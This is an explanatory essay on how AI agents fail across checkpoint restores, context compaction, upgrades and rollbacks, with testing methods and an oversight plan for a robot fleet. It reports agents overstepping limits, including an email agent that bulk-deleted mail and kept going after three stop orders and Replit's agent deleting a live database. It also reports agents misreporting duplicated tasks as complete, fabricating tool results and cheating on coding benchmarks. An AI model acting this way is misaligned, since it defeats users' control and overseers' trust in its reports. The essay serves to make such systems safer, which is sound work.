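*ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that has to send $500 to Bob. The agent generates a unique reference number, sends the payment and then crashes before the next checkpoint.

| Event | Agent's state | Bank's record |
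|---|---|---|
| Framework saves a checkpoint | Payment still to be made | No payment |
| Agent pays, using reference A | Payment A made | $500 paid under A |
| Agent crashes | Lost | $500 paid under A |
| Framework restores the checkpoint | Payment still to be made | $500 paid under A |
| Agent pays, using reference B | Payment B made | $500 paid under A and $500 under B |

The reference number is supposed to prevent this. If a second request arrives with the same number, the bank returns the first result and doesn't pay again. This makes the payment an *idempotent action*, one that has the same result whether the agent requests it once or several times.

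But the bank can recognise a retry only if it carries the same reference number. A conventional program can save its request and send an exact copy, whereas a language model writes the request again. Because the restored state doesn't contain reference A, the model generates a new one, reference B. Turning off the model's random choice of words doesn't guarantee an identical request, because small rounding differences in the processors can still change the text.

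A conventional program would also pay twice if it picked a random number for a payment request after its last checkpoint and was then restored. The standard remedy is to save the number before sending the request, but an agent's developer may not know that the model is making up the number. The model may also reword the payment's description, which makes the repeat harder to spot in the accounts.

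Zheng and colleagues tested the example with a simulated bank and Claude Code running an open model, Qwen3-32B. All 10 restores produced a second payment, and none of the 10 runs without a restore did. With only 10 restores, the true rate could be as low as 69%. A more important limitation is that the checkpoint always came just before the payment. The test therefore shows what happens when a restore goes back past a payment, but not how often restores do so.

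The fault also occurs outside the laboratory. Zheng and colleagues collected complaints about repeated actions and similar faults in 12 agent frameworks. CrewAI users reported duplicate emails, and users of the automation tool n8n reported repeated charges. None of the 12 frameworks guarantees that an external action happens exactly once.

### Five recovery faults

The duplicate payment is one of five faults that Wu and colleagues describe. All five can occur by accident, even when the checkpoint is undamaged and the restore works as documented.

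The saved state may be *incomplete*. Suppose an agent checks a website's settings file and notes that it is valid, but the checkpoint includes only the note. After a crash, the server rebuilds the folder from its original template, and the agent, relying on the note, publishes settings that nobody has checked. A file left out of the saved state can also be newer than the files restored around it. If Hermes returns a project to yesterday's version, a data file over 10 MB stays as it is today, and yesterday's code may not be able to read it.

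Saved parts can also be *inconsistent* because they come from different moments. For example, an agent fixes a bug, runs the tests and writes "tests passed" in its conversation. If someone then restores the files from before the fix but keeps the conversation, the agent may submit the faulty code without testing it again. Cline lets users restore the files, the conversation or both. Restoring only the files is useful if the agent has learned something worth keeping, but the user then has to tell it which of its earlier statements no longer apply.

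A consistent checkpoint can still be out of date. For example, if an agent saves a list of employees who may receive a confidential report, and one of them leaves the company before the restore, the agent could send the report to a former employee. Vague wording makes this fault more likely. Wu and colleagues found 1,357 phrases in agents' saved state whose meaning depended on outside conditions, including 222 uses of "now" and 178 of "current state". Writing "stock level at 14:05 on 3 March" instead of "current stock level" reduces the risk of error.

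*Divergent replay* means that the agent repeats a step and gets a different result. Suppose an agent checks a program before release by running 20 of its 100 tests, chosen at random, and only one of the 100 would reveal a serious bug. The first sample includes that test, but the agent crashes before recording the failure. After the restore, it draws another sample, which has an 80% chance of missing the bug. If the sample misses it, the agent releases the program.

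The remaining fault is an *unrecorded external effect*, which can cause problems other than duplicate payments. An agent may ask a cloud service for a new access key and crash before saving the key's name. After the restore, it requests another key and manages that one properly. The first key still works, but nobody knows it exists or needs cancelling.

### How often the faults appeared

To measure these faults, Wu and colleagues ran 347 tasks from two standard collections on each of the five systems, which makes 1,735 executions. They let each task finish, picked one of its checkpoints at random, restored it and repeated the later steps where necessary. AI agents looked for the faults in the records, and the researchers checked the results by hand. These are the shares of executions with each fault, calculated from their counts:

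| System | Incomplete | Inconsistent | Out of date | Divergent replay | Unrecorded effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | 86% | 0% | 29% | 66% | 4.9% |
| CrewAI | 95% | 0% | 0% | 80% | 2.0% |
| Hermes | 73% | 69% | 13% | 63% | 3.2% |
| Cline | 82% | 72% | 0% | 79% | 1.2% |
| E2B | 0% | 0% | 16% | 50% | 0.3% |
| All | 67.2% | 28.2% | 11.4% | 67.7% | 2.3% |

The clearest result is that E2B eliminated both faults in the agent's own state by saving files and memory together. But E2B doesn't save anything automatically, so the researchers took a snapshot after every tool call. A developer who takes fewer snapshots would lose more work in a crash and have more external actions to account for. The overall figure of 67.2% depends heavily on which systems were tested, since it is 84% for the other four.

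CrewAI's result for out-of-date state was zero because, in these tests, its checkpoint came before the agent had learned anything about the outside world, so nothing could go out of date. This result doesn't make CrewAI safer, and the agent had to repeat all of its work.

The percentages include differences that could have made the task fail or changed its outcome, even if they didn't, so they don't measure harm. For divergent replay, the researchers repeated the steps three times, which gave each execution several chances to diverge. They also restored tasks that had finished normally, so the results don't show how often agents crash.

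The 2.3% for unrecorded external effects mostly reflects the choice of tasks. Nearly all of them involved local files, databases or simulated environments, and few made lasting changes to an outside service, so the agents had few chances to duplicate an action such as a payment. The figure could be far higher for an agent that pays invoices all day.

### Why the order of saving and acting doesn't solve the problem

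A developer can prevent duplicate payments by having the agent save "paid" before it pays. But if the agent crashes between saving and paying, the restored agent will skip the payment even though it was never made.

Wu and colleagues tested 96 workflows both ways, with the agent acting before saving a checkpoint and saving before acting. Of these workflows, 30 made payments, 31 sent messages and 35 changed resources such as online accounts or servers. In every test, they caused a failure between the two operations, then resumed from the latest checkpoint. The result was wrong in 90 workflows when the agent acted first and in 93 when it saved first.

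Ordering alone is therefore not a remedy. In practice few crashes fall in that gap, so agents don't get 94% of their payments wrong. Suppose an agent makes 200 payments a day, crashes once a day at a random moment, and takes one second to save its state after each payment. It spends 200 of the day's 86,400 seconds in the gap, so it makes a duplicate payment about once every 14 months. If the workflow step also waits for a receipt, so that the gap lasts a minute, the agent makes a duplicate payment about once a week.

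LangGraph saves only at the end of a step, so developers can shorten the gap between a payment and the next save by giving the payment its own step. They can also choose whether the agent acts or saves first, depending on whether repeating or skipping the action would do less harm. A pharmacy would rather send a reminder twice than not at all, so its agent should send the reminder before saving. Repeating an insulin order and missing one are both serious mistakes, so the agent needs a way to find out whether the order was placed.

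### A safer way to restore an agent

Suppose the pharmacy's ordering agent crashes and staff have to restore it. They could go through these steps:

1. Block the agent's access to outside systems, so that it can't act on old information while staff check it.
2. Restore the conversation, files and running programs to the same moment. If something can't go back, tell the agent so.
3. List every external action since that moment, using a record kept outside the checkpoint.
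4. Ask each outside system whether the action took effect, and add the answers to the agent's state.
5. Check whether approvals and passwords are still valid and unused.
6. Repeat any test whose result the agent will rely on.
7. Put the user's standing instructions back in full.
8. Restore access, starting with permission to read but not to change anything.

A company with thousands of agents can't do this by hand after each crash, so the harness has to do most of it automatically.

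### Request numbers, records and asking what happened

The simplest protection against duplicates is a *stable request identifier*, a reference number that stays the same after the restore. The harness can create the number and save it before the agent acts, or take it from something fixed, such as the invoice number.

*Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) tested this remedy and several others in 25,930 trials with nine recent models and six simulated services. Requests timed out, arrived late or arrived twice. When every service accepted reference numbers, the share of trials with a duplicate fell from 28% to 4%. The remaining duplicates came from agents that sent the first request without a number or changed the number for the retry, for instance by adding "retry1" to it. The harness should therefore attach the number itself.

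Li's agents kept running after the failed request and could still see the number they had used. A restored agent may have lost it, so the improvement will carry over to restores only if the saved state includes the number. The outside service must also accept the number. In Li's original setup, only two of the eleven actions that are unsafe to repeat did so, and Li thinks many real services offer less support than that. The number must also identify a single action. If a company pays an invoice in two instalments and uses the invoice number for both, the bank will reject the second instalment or treat it as a repeat.

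A lasting record of external effects helps avoid repeated actions when a service doesn't accept reference numbers. Zheng and colleagues propose a program that sits between the agent and its tools and records every irreversible action. After a restore, a language model compares each new request with the record. If the request means the same as an earlier one, the program returns the earlier result without acting again. If the recipient or amount has changed, the program blocks the request until someone confirms that the action is new.

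They haven't built this program, and the comparing model might treat two genuine $500 payments to Bob as one, or miss a duplicate because the description has changed. Like a checkpoint, the record can also miss a payment if the agent crashes after paying but before recording it. Writing "about to pay" before each payment and "paid" afterwards at least shows which payments are in doubt.

For those, the agent has to ask the bank. In Li's trials, this worked well when the first request had gone through and only the reply was lost. The six strongest models, which had instructions to do everything exactly once, usually checked before trying again and produced duplicates in 0.5% of these cases. When the first request was still on its way, they produced duplicates in 56% of cases, because the check found nothing and they sent another request.

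Better reasoning can't fully solve this. Suppose the agent sees no payment at the bank. The request may have been lost, or it may still be waiting in a queue, and the agent can't tell which until a queued request takes effect. If the agent always pays again after a certain wait in case the request was lost, it will pay twice whenever a queued request is delayed longer than that.

Waiting before checking whether a request took effect helps if the longest possible delay is short and known. When late requests always took effect after 90 seconds, a two-minute wait gave the right result in 99% of trials. When the delay ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, an hour's wait gave the right result in 84% of trials, and the average task took 50 minutes. It helps a restored agent that a late request may have gone through by the time the agent is running again. But the agent may not know that it sent a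 request, and would then have no reason to check.

Asking a person can be safer than relying on a check that misses recent events. When a service gave Li's agents no way to look up past actions, the stronger models asked a human operator in 87% of cases after a fault. The duplicate rate was 13%, versus about 30% for comparable actions that the agents could look up themselves. However, the operator was simulated and always knew the truth, which a real operator may not.

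In 90% of the trials with a duplicate, the agent reported that it had completed the task, so comparing the bank's list of payments with the list of invoices is a much better check than reading the agent's report.

### Approvals that seem unused

A restore can also bring back permission that the agent has already used. Suppose a manager gives an agent a single-use code to delete one former customer's records. The agent deletes them, crashes, and restarts from a state saved just after it received the code. It may then use the same code to delete the records of the next customer in its queue, a deletion nobody has approved.

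Whether a used code works again depends on the server. Zheng and colleagues found that a simulated server that checked only whether the code was genuine accepted it again in both of two attempts. A server that kept a list of used codes rejected every repeat. Two attempts are enough here because a server that keeps no record of use cannot distinguish a used code from a new one.

The list of used codes must not be restored to an earlier version either. A user of Vault, a program that stores passwords and access codes, reported that a single-use code reappeared after Vault's database was restored. If a company restores its agent and its approval server from the same night's backup, both will treat a code used after that backup as unused.

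An approval should also name the exact action, including the recipient, the amount and, for software, the version of the files. The deletion code would then not work for a second customer. Naming the action doesn't prevent the agent from using an approval that has expired or that the manager has withdrawn. *Always-On Agents* proposes that saved information should influence an action only if a current permission covers it, which requires a check at the moment of acting. These safeguards create some extra work for the manager, because an agent that used up the code but crashed before deleting anything needs a new approval for the same job.

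Few agent designs offer much help with restoring saved state. *Always-On Agents* covers 435 works on agents with lasting memory. Only 27 of them include any way to roll back, while more than 260 deal with retrieving memories. The survey doesn't include every work on the subject, but the imbalance is large. Some of the rollback methods can only correct a stored fact, and others can reverse a half-finished task. Methods for undoing an effect on the outside world are rarer still.

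### Instructions lost when an agent's context is shortened

An agent can lose part of its state without crashing. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its *context window*. When a long session nears this limit, the harness usually has a model summarise the work so far, then deletes the original text and continues from the summary, a process called *compaction*. The summary works like an incomplete checkpoint, and an instruction it leaves out may exist nowhere else.

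In February 2026 this apparently happened to Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta, who was using an agent called OpenClaw to sort her email. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2026), Yue says she told the agent to suggest what to archive or delete, but not to act without her go-ahead. This had worked on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, and the agent "lost my original instruction".

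Her screenshots show the agent running commands to delete email in bulk. Between 6:00 and 6:03 p.m. she asked what it was doing and then told it three times to stop, but it carried on. She couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer it was on.

This is Yue's own account, and parts of it remain unclear. According to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, she had earlier removed all the "be proactive" instructions she could find from the agent's files, and thought she might have missed one. That article says the agent deleted a large part of her inbox, while the AI Incident Database's *Summer Yue* page says only that it "attempted to delete" emails. The lost instruction also doesn't explain why the agent ignored her new messages. An emergency stop shouldn't depend on the agent reading a message, and cutting off its access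 to the mailbox would have worked even if it ignored all of hers.

Yue called the episode a "rookie mistake" (Fortune, 2026), but her test was sensible. It used a small inbox, which never fills the context window, so it left out the state that triggered the failure. Tests also left out the state that triggered Claude Code's stale-session bug.

*Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) recreated the situation with an open model and simulated inboxes. Before compaction, the agent never deleted email without approval. After compaction, when a message told it to continue, it deleted email without approval in 30 of 100 sessions. This happened in 2 of the 25 sessions (8%) where the summary kept the instruction to get approval, and in 28 of the 75 (37%) where the summary dropped it.

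Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, provides stronger evidence that the missing rule, rather than the length of the session, causes the violations. One model never broke a company rule when it could see all of a long conversation, but broke it in 60% of trials when it worked from a summary that left the rule out. Adding the rule back to the same summary returned the rate to zero. Across seven models, one compaction raised the rate from 0% to 30%. However, Chen used very short summaries and found fewer violations with longer ones.

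Stronger models also lose rules. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, gave coding agents three rules against cheating. On average, about one rule was missing from the first summary and about two from the tenth, because each summary builds on the last and a lost rule can't return. Claude Opus 4.6's summaries omitted an average of 0.5 rules, and GPT-5.3-Codex's omitted 2.7. In this test, the lost rules did not explain the cheating, which had begun before the first summary.

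Task scores are a poor way to detect the loss. Two of the models scored about the same however often compaction occurred, because they could tell what they were building by reading their own files. Salle and colleagues also examined 44 real coding sessions, in which users had given 269 instructions before a compaction. The summaries lost 6% of the instructions about what to build, but 36% of those about how to work and 37% of those about what to leave alone. An agent can work out from a half-built program what the user wants it to do, but not that the user also said to leave the billing code alone.

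### Keeping instructions in force

The harness can store rules separately and add them after every compaction. This brought violations back to zero in Chen's tests and took about 47 tokens, or a sentence or two. Rules in the system prompt also survived, because harnesses usually don't summarize the system prompt.

Repeating a rule once may be less effective. When Wang and colleagues restated the instruction in the first message after compaction, the number of sessions with unapproved deletions fell from 30 to 13. In at least one session, the summary had changed the task from suggesting deletions to making them, so a restated rule could conflict with the summary's description of the task. Staff who resume an agent should therefore check that description as well as the summary's list of rules.

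A person or program also has to identify the rules, which users often mention in passing while asking for something else and may later change. Wang and colleagues built a tool that picks out these instructions and stores them separately from the summary. It kept more than 90% of them, while ordinary summaries kept an average of 17%. The instructions it lost could still include an important one, such as not to delete anything.

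Even an instruction that the agent can see is weak protection. Replit's agent deleted a live database despite repeated orders not to change anything. Software outside the model should control permission for serious actions. For example, an email agent could be allowed only to read messages and list those to delete, while a separate program deletes them once the user approves. The user has to approve each batch, and permissions can't enforce every rule, such as a request to write politely. But the agent would be unable to delete an inbox, even if a summary or a restore had removed all its instructions.

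## Testing the transition itself

Upgrading the Cassandra database from version 3.11.4 to 4.0 can leave neither version able to run, although each works on a clean machine. If the old version stored data in a form called compact storage, the new version fails to start. Before failing, it writes logs that the old version can't read, so rolling back crashes the old version too. Zhang and colleagues found this bug by running the upgrade. Testing each version by itself would have missed it, because the first crash requires the old version's data and the second requires the new version's logs.

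An AI agent can go through a similar change without crashing but work less well than it should. Goyal and Ray (2026), in *Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?*, replaced the embedding model, which turns passages into numbers so that an agent can search its memory by meaning. Converting the whole memory to the new model raised accuracy by 11.90 percentage points, while converting half raised it by only 4.96. No error message showed that the half conversion was incomplete.

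In the same study, two language models also read each other's notes. One model was 9.91 points more accurate with the other's notes than with its own, while the other was 13.28 points less accurate. After an update, the new model reads the old model's notes, and after a rollback the old model reads the new one's, so a team has to test both. The two models were small and came from different companies, so a routine update may have a smaller effect.

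### What upgrade failures look like

A 2021 study by Zhang and colleagues is still a good guide to the failures such tests have to find. They analysed 123 upgrade failures in eight programs that run across many computers, although 82 of the failures were in Cassandra and the file system HDFS. Two thirds of the upgrade failures affected all or most users, compared with 24% in an earlier study of failures in general, and 63% were found only after the new version's release.

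In 63% of the failures, the two versions made different assumptions about the same data, which was usually in storage and otherwise in messages between machines. In another 33%, the upgrade clashed with an ordinary operation. For example, a program writing to HDFS waits 30 seconds for a storage machine that is restarting. An upgrade usually takes longer, so the program wrongly marks the machine as permanently bad. Outdated settings and incompatible libraries caused the rest.

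Many of these failures were easy to reproduce. Running the program's ordinary stress test with default settings during an upgrade exposes half of them. Adding the developers' existing unit tests, which check small pieces of code, raises the share to more than 70%. More than 80% of the failures need only two consecutive versions to reproduce, none needs more than three machines, and almost 90% need no special timing.

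Zhang and colleagues then built DUPTester, a tool that runs existing tests around an upgrade. It found 20 previously unknown failures in four programs, but triggered only 5 of 15 known failures chosen at random from their sample. It missed some because the converted unit tests left out settings that the new version had introduced, and others because no existing test supplied the required inputs. Developers can therefore start by reusing existing tests, which takes little extra work, but they also need new ones.

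In a follow-up, Han and colleagues found 15 more upgrade bugs in the latest stable versions of three such programs. Six crashed the whole cluster and four lost or corrupted data. To save time, their tool first runs ordinary operations on the old version and carries out the upgrade only if those operations leave unusual data behind.

The 2021 study predates today's AI agents, but it is still relevant to an agent's harness, which is ordinary software that saves state in one version and reads it in another. The main difference is that an agent's failures can be less visible. About 70% of the failures in the study had obvious symptoms, such as a crash, and DUPTester looks for crashes and error messages. A model that misreads the previous model's notes will usually keep answering, so a test of an agent also has to check whether its actions were right.

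### A test plan

Suppose the pharmacy chain is about to update its ordering agent. Its engineers could plan the test like this:

1. List the states. The agent may be running the old version or the new one, waiting for a manager's approval, stopped, or restored from a checkpoint. During a rolling replacement, both versions run at once.
2. List the permitted moves between states, such as update, rollback, pause and restore. The list should include sequences. If engineers update, roll back and update again, the last update starts with data that the rollback left behind.
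3. Write down what must remain true throughout. Each order reaches the supplier exactly once. The spending limit and the safety filter are on whenever the agent can act. An approval works once, and only for the order it names. The agent finishes the job or tells somebody that it can't.
4. Interrupt each move at each point, for instance by killing the program after every save and every external action. Causing failures on purpose in this way is called *fault injection*.
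5. Make the operators' mistakes too. *Why Do Upgrades Fail and What Can We Do About It?* lists four kinds: leaving out a step, doing it wrongly, adding an unnecessary one and doing steps in the wrong order.
6. Compare the outcome with a record kept outside the agent, such as the supplier's list of orders.

In *Resume Means Resume*, Khan (2026) ran tests of this kind on five toolkits for building agents. One test task on LangGraph saved its state in five operations, and Khan killed the program after each. The restarted program repeated completed work every time except after the fifth operation, when the task was already finished.

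The outside record showed a fault that CrewAI's own state did not. After a crash, CrewAI reset its counter and ran a completed step again, so the final count was still correct. If that step had charged a customer's card, the customer would have paid twice while the agent's records showed one payment.

Approvals need a test in which two copies of the program resume at the same moment. In LangGraph, delivering an approval again after the action had finished did no harm. But when 16 processes delivered the same approval at once, the action ran 16 times. This happened in all ten repetitions on each of two databases. The risk lasts until the approved action finishes, so a slow payment leaves more time for a duplicate than a fast one.

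Requiring the agent to finish the job prevents a system from passing the test by doing nothing. The toolkit pydantic-graph, for example, repeated no actions after a crash in the middle of a step, but only because it couldn't resume at all.

### Twenty-four cases and how to choose among them

To test a single order, the pharmacy's engineers let one version start the task, kill that version partway through and have the other take over. The new version can take over from the old (an update) or the old from the new (a rollback). The task can start fresh, resume after a pause or be restored from a checkpoint, and the engineers can interrupt it at four points. Two directions, three starting conditions and four interruption points make 2 × 3 × 4 = 24 cases.

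If the agent has four tools and its saved data can be in any of three formats, there are 24 × 4 × 3 = 288 cases. Running each case 20 times, at five minutes a run, takes 480 hours of computer time.

*Pairwise coverage* reduces the number. It requires every pair of values, such as "rollback" and "restored", to occur together in at least one case, but not every combination of three or more. For the original 24 cases, these 12 are enough:

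| Point of interruption | Fresh task | Resumed task | Restored task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before sending the order | Update | Rollback | Update |
| After sending, before the reply | Rollback | Update | Rollback |
| After the reply, before the save | Update | Rollback | Update |
| After the save | Rollback | Update | Rollback |

Of the 288 cases, 16 well-chosen ones cover every pair of factor values. No smaller set can, because four tools and four interruption points already make 16 pairs, and each case covers only one of them. The reduction grows with the number of factors.

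Some bugs require two conditions. Han and colleagues describe one in Cassandra that appeared only when a table had both a deleted column and several indexes. Two tables with one condition each did not trigger it, so the conditions have to occur in the same piece of data, not just in the same test run.

Pairwise coverage can miss a fault that depends on three conditions. Suppose the agent orders twice only if a task has been restored, is interrupted between the reply and the save, and is then followed by a rollback. The table combines the first two conditions only with an update, so its tests would miss the fault.

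Engineers should therefore test every combination where a failure would be most severe. The pharmacy may be unable to cancel a duplicate order, so its engineers could run all 72 cases that involve the ordering tool. Another 12 cases would cover every pair for the other three tools, which look up prices or draft messages. All 84 cases would take 140 hours.

### Fault injection with agents

Most recent work on fault injection for agents studies failed tools or interrupted actions, but the same methods apply to version changes. Xu (2026), in *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, injected ten types of fault into a program that carries out agents' actions, such as updating a support ticket. In 200 cases with a crash or a repeated request, simpler versions of the program repeated the action 117 times. The full version, which records actions and has the target recognise repeats, never repeated an action.

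Xu then disabled the step in which the program queries the target to find out what happened. There were still no repeated actions, but in all 100 crashes that came just after an action, the program could not determine whether the action had taken effect. This version would have passed a test that counts only duplicates. An agent in that position may leave an order unconfirmed until somebody investigates.

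The full version, with all the safeguards, handled about a seventh as many actions per second as the simplest one. It also did not mark an action as complete without saved evidence, so when Xu made saving the evidence fail, 75 of 100 actions stayed unresolved. Testers should therefore also test what happens when the safeguards themselves fail.

Systems that use more capable models still need these tests. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (Iannillo and Owotogbe, 2026) tested agents on two open models, with 20 billion and 120 billion weights. Tool faults cut the average task-completion score from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10, and the larger model did not keep a larger share of its score than the smaller one. However, many of the injected faults were permanent, whereas a tool that is restarting usually becomes available again.

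Tests should also include faults that produce no error message. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) points out that agents sometimes invent results even when they can see an error, and that a truncated result gives them no error to notice. A half-converted database could return such a result during an update.

### Simulated services and random output

Testers rarely inject faults into a real bank or supplier, so they build an imitation. *AgentFaultBench* (2026), for example, uses its own isolated copy of GitLab, a program for storing and managing code. The imitation's rules can determine the result. In a follow-up test by Xu, the simpler programs carried out 66 of 100 actions twice after a lost or delayed reply. The target rejected the repeats of the other 34 because it accepts those changes only from a certain starting state. A different mix of actions would have given a different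 percentage.

An imitation can also contain mistakes. Li wrote 31 tests with scripted agents to confirm that late replies, repeated requests and other faults behaved as intended. The tests show that the imitation follows its specification, but not that a real supplier behaves the same way. Many companies offer a test version of their service, which the pharmacy could at least use to check whether two orders with the same reference number produce one delivery.

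In *SecondChance*, a simulated user responds to what the agent does next. Replayed answers from the original user might not fit, because the agent may now ask a different question.

Random output also complicates testing, because the same fault can lead to different events. *SSCBench* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1,191 runs with injected faults in simulated shops and airlines. In one example, a booking tool reported success without changing the booking. One agent told the customer that the flight had changed and only then checked the booking, while another checked first and still said that the flight had changed. A simple failure count would treat the two alike, although the first agent needs to check earlier and the second needs to act on what it finds.

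In 44 runs, an agent relied on false information and evidence against that information appeared at some point. The evidence appeared before the agent first used the information in only 17 of those runs. Testers therefore have to record the order of events in each run as well as repeat each case.

The number of runs matters too. When Khan tested one approval step with real models, neither of the two Claude models produced a violation in 40 runs, but the true rate for each could be as high as 9%.

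Most of Khan's tests used scripted tasks with no language model, so each gave the same result every time and could cover many interruption points. Engineers could save time by testing the harness this way first, then doing the slow repeated runs only for cases where the model's choices matter.

### The exact build and the long-idle session

A test result applies only to the combination of software that ran. Khan first observed that one CrewAI setting wrote no checkpoints, but withdrew the finding because the same setting wrote them in an environment with fixed versions of every component. The pharmacy should test the exact files it will release, with the same libraries, settings and instructions. Anthropic drew a similar lesson from Claude Code's memory fault.

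Short tests also miss faults that appear only after a session has been idle for a long time. Engineers can simulate the wait by moving the clock forward, and should test just before and just after every time limit in the system. If the pharmacy agent's login expires after 30 minutes, its cache after an hour and an approval after a day, that takes six tests. A seventh should simulate two idle days, so that all three have expired. Engineers have to move every component's clock together, or the agent may resume with a login that would have expired in real use.

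A cold start also needs its own test. Google recommends integration tests, which run the parts of a system together, because unit tests don't reproduce the conditions in which the system runs.

### Rollback drills

Engineers who first try a rollback during an emergency have to find its faults while customers wait. Google Cloud recommends rolling back while the new release is working well, then updating again. If the rollback breaks something, engineers can return to the new release and look for the cause without time pressure. The drill also tests the update a second time, on data the old version has just handled.

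For an agent, the drill should include work in progress. The pharmacy's engineers could start an order on the new version, let it wait for approval, roll back, and then have the manager approve the order. They should also time the rollback.

Larger drills can reveal dependencies that nobody has listed. According to O'Reilly's *Google DiRT*, Google has since 2006 run a programme of drills in which engineers deliberately cause failures in important systems. The reasoning is that a staged emergency is much easier to analyse than a real one.

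A drill on a live system can cause a real emergency. Google's *Emergency Response* describes a drill that led to an outage. The outage lasted longer because the procedures for reversing the drill were faulty, and nobody had tried them in a test environment. Google now requires thorough testing of the rollback before any drill on that scale.

Whether a live drill is worth the risk depends on what it might break. Suppose the pharmacy runs four drills a year, each with a 2% chance of causing an hour's outage. The drills then cause about five minutes of outage a year on average. Suppose it also needs two real rollbacks a year and, without drills, each has a 20% chance of going wrong and adding three hours. The expected delay is 72 minutes a year. If drills reduce that chance to 5%, the expected delay falls to 18 minutes, a saving of 54 minutes for about five minutes of added outage.

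If a failed drill could send duplicate orders for controlled drugs, the engineers should run it on a copy of the system with no connection to real suppliers, because returning to the newer version wouldn't recall the orders. They can run other drills on the live system, limited to a few customers and to actions they can reverse, at a quiet hour when someone is ready to stop the drill.

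## Overseeing transitions: authority, monitoring and rules

A procedure that worked in rehearsal still needs someone with the authority to start it and someone with the authority to stop it. Knight Capital's technical staff, for instance, had no clear guidance on when to disconnect their faulty order router. *AI incident response plans*, a guide from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, lists "who can make the 'no-go' decision" among the things a company should know before anything fails.

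Stopping a change should require less authority than starting one. A needless stop usually loses a few minutes of work, whereas failing to stop may injure somebody, so anyone nearby should be able to stop a change without asking. A named person should decide whether to restart, after finding out why the work stopped. Some stops are themselves dangerous, as when robotaxis halted in San Francisco junctions, so the plan also has to specify what the machine does when someone stops it. For example, a robot carrying a load might have to set it down first.

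The overseer then decides which protections will be off, on which machines and until when, and what will switch them back on. "Until the work is finished" is a poor end time, because people forget to restore protections mostly when a job is interrupted. The overseer also decides in advance what evidence will be required for a return to service, because a tired team deciding this afterwards will be tempted to accept whatever evidence it has.

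Large organisations can divide these duties. The EU's code of practice for developers of general-purpose models requires those with the riskiest models to allocate four responsibilities. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) lists these as oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. In a warehouse, the operations manager could own the risk of an update, a safety engineer could monitor it, an auditor from another department could check their work, and a director could oversee all three. A small firm may not have four people to spare, but it should still avoid leaving the decision to return the system to service solely to the person whose deadline depends on it.

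### A change record for a robot fleet

Suppose a warehouse has 60 mobile robots that use cameras to find their way. A *perception model* called P7 picks out people, pallets and shelves in the images. The supplier offers a new version, P8, which recognises people better in dim light. Each robot also has a laser scanner that cuts the motors if anything comes too close, and the update leaves the scanner alone. Before the work begins, the safety engineer writes down the plan:

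| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Change | P7 to P8 on 60 robots; scanners, speed limits and route planner stay the same |
| Who may start it | The operations manager, after the safety engineer signs the test results |
| Who may stop it | Anyone in the building |
| Who may restart it | The safety engineer |
| Protection off | Camera-fault alert, on four robots, from 22:00 to 22:45 |
| What restores it | A timer; the motors stay locked out until the alert is back on |
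| Evidence for return to service | 300 runs towards a test dummy with no miss, every alert on, the right version on every robot |
| Way back | P7 stays on each robot; a rehearsed rollback took 12 minutes |

The camera-fault alert has to be off for a while because recalibrating a camera sets it off repeatedly. The rest of the record is a log:

| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| Monday, 21:40 | The safety engineer signs the results, the operations manager approves the start, and a technician blocks all other updates |
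| 22:00 | In a closed aisle, the technician locks out the motors of robots 1 to 4, silences their camera-fault alerts and installs P8 |
| 22:45 | The timer restores the alerts; robot 3's alert sounds because its calibration is unfinished, so robot 3 stays locked out |
| 22:50 | The other three robots begin their runs, one a minute each |
| 23:16 | Robot 2 fails to slow down for the dummy crouching behind a pallet, the scanner stops the robot, and the technician stops the trial |
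| 23:40 | All four robots are on P7 again; the safety engineer checks their versions, alerts and calibration and returns them to service |
| Thursday | The supplier finds that P8's training included too few half-hidden people and sends P8.1; the safety engineer opens a new record |
| Next Monday | Four robots with P8.1 complete 300 runs with no miss |
| Tuesday to Saturday | Twelve robots use P8.1 in one zone |
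| Sunday | All 60 robots receive P8.1; the safety engineer confirms every version and alert and closes the record |

Without the timer at 22:45, the technician could have started the runs with all four alerts silent, including the one on the badly calibrated robot. The downside was that one robot sat idle for an hour.

The number of runs mattered too. Robot 2's miss came after nearly 80 runs in total, so P8 would have passed a test of 50. Even 300 clean runs are consistent with a true miss rate of about 1%, and that estimate covers only the poses the testers tried. If the fleet met a crouching worker ten times a day, a 1% rate would mean a miss about every ten days. This is why the scanner has to stay on and why P8.1 went to 12 robots before it went to 60.

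### How monitoring weakens during a change

Monitoring often gets worse just when an overseer most needs it, most obviously because people silence alerts to get the work done. Silencing one type of alert on four robots for 45 minutes leaves 3 robot-hours uncovered. Silencing the whole fleet for an eight-hour night is easier, but it leaves 480 robot-hours uncovered. A narrower alternative is to keep recording the alerts and send them to the technician doing the work instead of the control room. The technician then has to read many false alarms and may start to ignore the alerts.

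Resetting a monitor's baseline after an update can hide a fault for a long time. Many monitors raise an alarm when a measurement moves too far from its usual level, which an update may change. Suppose a vehicle fleet has 2 near misses per 1,000 trips and the alarm sounds at 3, 50% above the baseline. If an update raises the rate to 6 and an engineer recalculates the baseline from the new version's first week, the alarm won't sound until the rate reaches 9. Keeping the old baseline alongside the new one prevents this, but the monitor will then also flag intended changes in behaviour.

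A staged rollout has advantages, but it makes a problem with the new version harder to detect in the fleet's average. If 4 robots out of 60 have the new version and their near-miss rate is 6, compared with 2 for the rest, the fleet's average is only 2.27. The alarm doesn't go off until 15 robots have the new version. Calculating the rate separately for each version would reveal the difference earlier, though with few robots it takes many trips to distinguish a tripled rate from chance.

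Updating the monitor together with the model is harder to guard against. If the robots count their near misses using the same cameras and perception model they navigate with, a model that fails to detect crouching people will also miss the times a robot nearly hit them. The recorded number of near misses then falls because the model got worse. The remedy is to measure at least one thing that doesn't depend on the updated part, in this case the number of emergency stops triggered by the laser scanner.

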